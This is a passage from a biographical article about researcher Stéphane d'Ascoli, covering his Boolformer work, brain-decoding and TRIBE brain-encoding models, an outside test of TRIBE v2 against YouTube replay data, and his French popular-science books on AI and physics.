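d'Ascoli, Renard and colleagues (2023), in *Boolformer*, used the recipe for logic. Written with researchers at EPFL and Apple, the paper describes a transformer that receives rows of zeros and ones and writes a formula made of AND, OR and NOT. One short formula separated poisonous from edible mushrooms with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.96 out of 1. The model was also competitive with the best methods for inferring which genes switch others on or off, and much faster.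 It stopped finding exact formulas when they needed more than about 100 operations. Versions with up to 450 million parameters performed hardly any better than the standard one with 60 million, which the team could not explain.

### The move from EPFL to Meta

The AI4science programme hired fellows to work across several EPFL laboratories. Mathis circulated a call, with a deadline of 31 October 2022, for one-year fellowships that were expected to be renewed for at least a second year. D'Ascoli still gave EPFL as his affiliation in October 2023, when *ODEFormer* appeared. By December 2024 he shared an affiliation with Jean-Rémi King and other members of King's group at Meta, on a paper about decoding words from brain activity. He therefore moved from EPFL to Meta between those two dates. The 2024 paper with King in ML Anthology's list does not narrow the range much, because conference papers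 often appear long after the work is done.

### Reading words from brain recordings

In December 2024, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues released *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants*. Other researchers had decoded language from electrodes implanted in a few patients' brains. Sensors outside the skull are far safer but pick up a much weaker signal. The team combined recordings from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Participants had read or heard five million words in English, French or Dutch.

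The model outperformed existing methods and could identify some words that were absent from its training data. Decoding worked better with MEG than with EEG, and better for reading than for listening. The most useful finding for planning such studies may be that recording many hours from each participant helps more than repeating the same material across many people. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. *HDND* (2026) again describes word decoding from outside the skull as particularly difficult, though its method scored above a comparable baseline in all nine test conditions.

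D'Ascoli had a smaller part in two studies of language production that Meta released in February 2025. Meta AI lists him as sixth of seven authors, with Jarod Levy first, on *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, a paper on recovering text from people's brain activity as they type. He is third of eight authors on a companion paper about how the brain produces language.

### TRIBE

A brain encoding model predicts the brain activity that a text, sound or film will produce, the reverse of decoding words from brain activity. Such models had usually covered one sense at a time, with a separate linear model for each person. In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) built one nonlinear model for text, sound and video and trained it on several people at once.

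The training data came from four people who each spent more than 80 hours in an fMRI scanner watching six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films. The scanner recorded the whole brain every 1.49 seconds. The organisers of Algonauts 2025, a competition in predicting brain activity, averaged the signal within each of 1,000 regions, and TRIBE predicts these averages.

TRIBE starts with three existing AI models, whose parameters stay fixed. Llama 3.2, a language model, processes each word of the dialogue along with the 1,024 words before it. Wav2Vec-BERT processes the soundtrack, and V-JEPA 2 processes the preceding four seconds of video. Twice per second, TRIBE takes these models' internal activity rather than their final outputs. It compresses each stream to 1,024 numbers and joins the results.

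An eight-layer transformer then combines information across a window of about two and a half minutes. This is useful because blood flow lags several seconds behind neural activity, and because the response to a scene may depend on what came earlier. A final layer, different for each participant, turns the result into the 1,000 predictions. During training, the team randomly blanked out one or two of the streams so the model could also handle a silent film or a podcast.

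For the competition they averaged 1,000 such models with different random starts and settings, giving more weight in each region to the models that did best there. D'Ascoli had already used averaging in the doctoral work to counter random differences between networks.

The score was the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, averaged over regions and people. On films unlike those in training, TRIBE scored 0.2146 and came first of 263 teams, ahead of a runner-up with 0.2096. The margin was only 0.005, and the third-placed team did better on one of the four participants, but d'Ascoli and colleagues call the margin substantial and point out that it exceeds the gap between second and fifth place. The score also varied greatly with the material, from 0.32 for an unseen season of *Friends* to 0.26 for *Pulp Fiction* and 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

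The competition result does not reveal which parts of the design mattered, so the team retrained TRIBE with parts removed.

| Version of TRIBE | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.22 |
| Audio only | 0.24 |
| Video only | 0.25 |
| Text and video | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.31 |
| All three, trained separately for each person | 0.29 |
| All three, without the transformer | 0.23 |

The transformer and a second stream each made a large difference, but the third stream added little. Combining the streams helped most in brain regions that link the senses. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, the video-only version did better than the full model.

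A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 looks low, but part of every fMRI recording is noise that no model could predict. The participants had watched two of the films twice, and the correlation $\rho_{\text{self}}$ between the two viewings gives an estimate of the highest score $\rho_{\max}$ that a perfect model could reach. The team divided TRIBE's correlation $\rho$ by this ceiling:

$$\rho_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\rho}{\rho_{\max}}, \qquad \rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2\rho_{\text{self}}}{1+\rho_{\text{self}}}}$$

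The average was 0.54, which they describe as capturing "54% of explainable variance". That overstates the result, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which here is roughly $0.54^2$, or 29% of the explainable variance. TRIBE came close to the ceiling in the regions for hearing and language but missed most of the predictable signal elsewhere.

### TRIBE v2 and simulated experiments

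Four participants are too few to represent people in general, and 1,000 regions give a coarse picture. d'Ascoli and colleagues released a larger version, TRIBE v2, on 26 March 2026; the paper's current version dates from May. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain and 8,802 small volumes deeper inside. The data cover 720 people and more than 1,100 hours of fMRI, but the researchers trained the main model on only 25 people, each scanned for many hours, and kept the other 695 for testing.

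The model has no participant-specific layer for a new person, so the team replaced those layers with a shared "unseen subject" layer in a random tenth of training cases. The shared layer learns to predict a typical response.

They then compared its predictions with the average response of each test group. For comparison, they measured how well one participant's recording matched the average of the others. TRIBE v2 came closer to the average than most individual participants did. In the dataset with the cleanest recordings, its correlation was near 0.4, about twice that of the median participant. The model has an advantage here because a single recording contains noise and personal quirks that averaging removes, and the model's prediction is free of that noise. The result suggests that researchers could use the model to estimate a group's response before paying for scans. To predict a particular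 person's responses, they trained the model further on at most an hour of that person's data, and it scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch.

The more ambitious use is to run experiments on the model instead of on people. The team repeated several classic studies this way and compared the results with real scans from a French project, Individual Brain Charting. In one study, they showed the model pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters for one second each, and computed which parts of the brain it predicted would respond more to one category than to the others. The resulting maps showed the regions that neuroscientists associate with each category, including the fusiform face area for faces. In the language experiments, the model predicted a response further towards the left side of the brain for whole sentences than for lists of words, as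 in real participants.

All of these effects were already known. Recovering them is a reasonable check on the model, but predicting an unknown effect and then confirming it in a scanner would be a stronger test. The model also represents the brain only as a passive observer, without decisions or actions, and fMRI is too slow to show the millisecond timing of neurons.

### An outside test on YouTube videos

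In July 2026, two researchers outside Meta tested whether the model's predictions of brain activity also relate to behaviour. Advertisers and video producers could use a model that identifies which moments hold people's attention. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, ran the released TRIBE v2 on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos. For each second, they reduced the predicted activity to one number, its overall strength across the cortex, and compared the resulting curve with YouTube's graph of the most replayed moments.

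Viewers tend to replay the opening of a video whatever it contains, so Sahu and Pandey first removed the general trend over time from both curves. The remaining correlation averaged 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack gave a similar correlation, 0.040. Analyzing particular brain networks separately did not improve the result.

A model trained to predict replays from the full pattern of predicted brain activity did no better than the average replay curve of the other videos, which uses no brain predictions. Both reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos the model had not seen. At one point the model's score had seemed to show a strong effect, but the model had learned the usual shape of a replay curve and nothing specific to each video.

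The test gives good reason not to use TRIBE v2 as a ready-made measure of engagement. Nobody scanned people watching these videos, so the test does not show how accurately the model predicts fMRI or whether real brain activity would have predicted the replays. Sahu and Pandey also looked only at the cortex, while earlier studies that forecast people's choices from brain scans relied heavily on reward regions deeper in the brain. With 48 videos, all already popular, they could not rule out a correlation below about 0.1.

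They suspect that the model's focus on the typical response removes the variation that would matter for behaviour. Their evidence is thin. The video features fed into TRIBE contained a little video-specific information about replays, of borderline statistical significance, which the predicted brain activity lacked. They also trained separate encoding models for the four Algonauts participants and checked whether moments when the four predicted responses agreed were replayed more often, as one earlier study of real brain recordings might suggest. The correlation was −0.04, also indistinguishable from zero.

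## French books on AI and physics written alongside the research

Between 2020 and 2022, d'Ascoli published four books in French for readers without scientific training, two on artificial intelligence and two on physics. The Paris publisher First released all four. On his homepage from his doctoral years, d'Ascoli says he loves communicating science to a general audience and wrote the books to do so.

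| Book | Published | Co-author | Pages | d'Ascoli's research papers of the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comprendre la révolution de l'intelligence artificielle* ("Understanding the AI revolution") | 2020 | | | *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, *Triple Descent* |
| *L'intelligence artificielle en 5 minutes par jour* ("AI in 5 minutes a day") | 2020 | | | The same |
| *Voyage au cœur de l'espace-temps* ("Journey to the heart of space-time") | 2021 | Arthur Touati | | *ConViT* |
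| *Voyage au cœur de l'atome* ("Journey to the heart of the atom") | 28 April 2022 | Adrien Bouscal | 216 | Two papers on finding formulas with transformers |
| *L'intelligence artificielle en 5 minutes par jour*, second edition | 7 November 2024 | | 160 | *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* |

### Two introductions to AI

D'Ascoli's own CV and homepage list *Comprendre la révolution de l'intelligence artificielle* but give little beyond the title. More is known about its companion, *L'intelligence artificielle en 5 minutes par jour* (2024), a paperback of about 9 by 12 centimetres that teaches the basics in daily five-minute lessons, with illustrations and a glossary. According to the summary in a French defence ministry library's record, the lessons start from things readers have probably heard of or used, such as ChatGPT, facial recognition, voice assistants,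 driverless cars, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go.

The mention of ChatGPT cannot date from the first edition, because OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. The book trade lists the same ISBN as a second edition, d'Ascoli's *Petit livre de l'Intelligence artificielle en 5 minutes par jour, 2e éd* (2024), although the library record does not. Publishers normally call a book a new edition only when the text has changed, so d'Ascoli probably revised it. Neither record specifies the changes, and the publisher may have rewritten the summary without changing the lessons.

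There appears to be no readily available public statement by d'Ascoli on the dangers or social effects of AI.

### Explaining relativity

The publisher First, which had already published d'Ascoli, suggested a book on relativity, his first on physics, according to Touati in *Writing a popular science book during one's thesis* (2021), an interview published by Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Touati, a friend from ENS, was then a doctoral student in mathematics at École polytechnique, working on Einstein's equations and, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Arthur Touati*, on high-frequency gravitational waves. The two lived in the same place during two Covid lockdowns and used the time to write.

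d'Ascoli and Touati's *Voyage au cœur de l'espace-temps* (2021) covers relativity and what physicists have built on it, from black holes and the birth of the universe to dark matter and dark energy. An audiobook came out the same year, with a PDF to accompany it.

Touati introduces the subject through geometry, since everyone has done some at school. In Newton's physics, the Moon circles the Earth because a force pulls it. In Einstein's, matter curves space-time and the Moon goes straight ahead through it, with no such force acting. Touati also likes to tell non-specialists the history, including how mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein applied it to gravity.

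The interview also shows that the two authors think differently about the equivalence principle, a central idea. By Touati's account, d'Ascoli sees it as a new way of saying that all objects fall at the same speed. Touati prefers to say that there is a local coordinate system in which the "Christoffel symbols" cancel out, and adds, "I find this more concrete!"

The two versions are closer than they sound. In Newton's physics, mass has two separate jobs. It determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object, and it determines how hard the object is to accelerate:

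$$m_{\text{inertial}}\, a = m_{\text{gravitational}}\, g$$

Experiments find the two masses equal, so they cancel and, without air resistance, every object falls with the same acceleration $g$. Newton's theory doesn't explain why the masses are equal, and Einstein took their equality as a clue. In a lift whose cable has snapped, the passenger and dropped keys fall together, so the keys seem to float. Inside the lift, gravity has in effect disappeared, which an ordinary force would not do.

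General relativity replaces the force with an equation for the straightest possible path through space-time:

$$\frac{d^2x^\mu}{d\tau^2} = -\,\Gamma^\mu_{\alpha\beta}\,\frac{dx^\alpha}{d\tau}\frac{dx^\beta}{d\tau}$$

In d'Ascoli's version, $x^\mu$ stands for the object's four coordinates, three of space and one of time, and $\tau$ is the time on a clock that travels with it. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each run over all four coordinates, and the results are added up. The $\Gamma$ terms are Touati's Christoffel symbols, which describe how the coordinate grid stretches and bends from point to point. The object's mass does not appear in the equation, so all objects released in the same way follow the same path.

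For Touati's version, one switches to the coordinates of the falling lift, where all the $\Gamma$ terms can be made zero at any chosen point. The right-hand side is then zero, so the keys have no acceleration.

The word "local" matters because in a very wide lift, two sets of keys dropped at opposite ends would slowly drift towards each other, as both fall towards the centre of the Earth. No choice of coordinates removes this drift, which comes from the curvature of space-time.

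A general reader can picture d'Ascoli's version at once but would need some university mathematics to follow Touati's. A book for beginners might benefit from both authors, since d'Ascoli could keep it readable while Touati made sure it was exact.

### Quantum physics in ten inventions

D'Ascoli wrote his next book, *Voyage au cœur de l'atome* (2022), with Adrien Bouscal. It introduces quantum physics, the theory of matter and light at the smallest scales, through ten inventions that depend on it, including magnetic levitation, atomic clocks, quantum computers, quantum cryptography and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

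Each invention gives the reader a practical reason to learn an unfamiliar concept. Many readers, for example, have had an MRI scan, which relies on spin, a quantum property that is hard to picture in the abstract. Spin makes hydrogen nuclei act like tiny magnets, and a scanner's strong magnetic field lines up slightly more of them in one direction than in the other. Radio pulses then disturb the nuclei, which give off signals as they recover. These signals differ from one tissue to another.

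The publisher's description also includes the question of whether quantum computers threaten the security of personal data. They could, because much of today's encryption depends on calculations that are too slow for ordinary computers but that a large enough quantum computer could do quickly.

*Voyage au cœur de l'atome* was one of five finalists in the general-reader category of the 2022 Prix Roberval, an annual competition for works in French that explain technology. The University of Technology of Compiègne runs the competition, which is open to entries from all French-speaking countries. The main jury gave the category's prize to *La saga CRISPR*, Aline Richard Zivohlava's book on gene editing. A separate panel of three journalists gave *Voyage au cœur de l'atome* the "coup de cœur des médias", or media favourite award. The citation calls the authors "two young doctoral students" and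 says the book is very attractive because it links the concepts to applications.

Independent reviews of the four books are scarce. A customer of the audiobook seller Audible wrote in July 2022 that the space-time book was very good overall and made them want to find out more. The comment and the prize citation contain no criticism, but both are only a few lines long and do not examine the explanations, so they are weak evidence of how much a beginner would understand.

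### Teaching and talks

D'Ascoli explained science to students before he wrote about it for the public. He gave weekly physics examinations to preparatory-class students at the lycées Henri-IV, Saint-Louis and Michelet. Students typically work through a problem at the board while the examiner questions them, so the examiner regularly hears where explanations break down. In autumn 2019, d'Ascoli also assisted Marc Lelarge with a deep learning course at ENS that covered theory and applications.

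In June 2019 d'Ascoli also lectured on generative models, which produce new text, images or sound, at an Inria summer school in Paris. The other talks on his CV were for researchers. In 2020 he spoke about double and triple descent at the theoretical physics centre in Trieste, the Les Houches summer school and the DeepMath conference. He gave the Trieste talk, "Reconciling double descent with older ideas", in May, the month before *Triple Descent* appeared as a preprint.

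### How the books relate to the research

Both AI books came out during d'Ascoli's doctorate, and the relativity book also dates largely from that period. France's first two lockdowns were in the spring and autumn of 2020, and his CV from around the end of that year already lists the book for 2021.

The AI books mostly address different questions from d'Ascoli's doctorate. In his theoretical papers, he studies why a network with too many parameters still predicts well. The "5 minutes" book, judging by its summary, explains what AI products do and how they work. A few of its subjects are close to work he had done. He had generated training sentences for voice assistants at Snips in 2019, and facial recognition uses networks of the kind he studied in the papers on convolutions. Deepfakes come from generative models, the subject of the summer school lecture. AlphaGo and driverless cars are further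 from his research, since his CV lists no work on games or driving.

The relativity book is closer to d'Ascoli's earlier research. Touati describes relativity as the subject where their two fields meet, and d'Ascoli had spent part of 2017 calculating the light that pairs of black holes should give off before they merge. But by the time they wrote the book, he had left astrophysics, while Touati was still working on relativity every day. *Voyage au cœur de l'atome* draws more on d'Ascoli's education in theoretical physics than on any research. When it came out in April 2022, his papers were about training transformers to write formulas.
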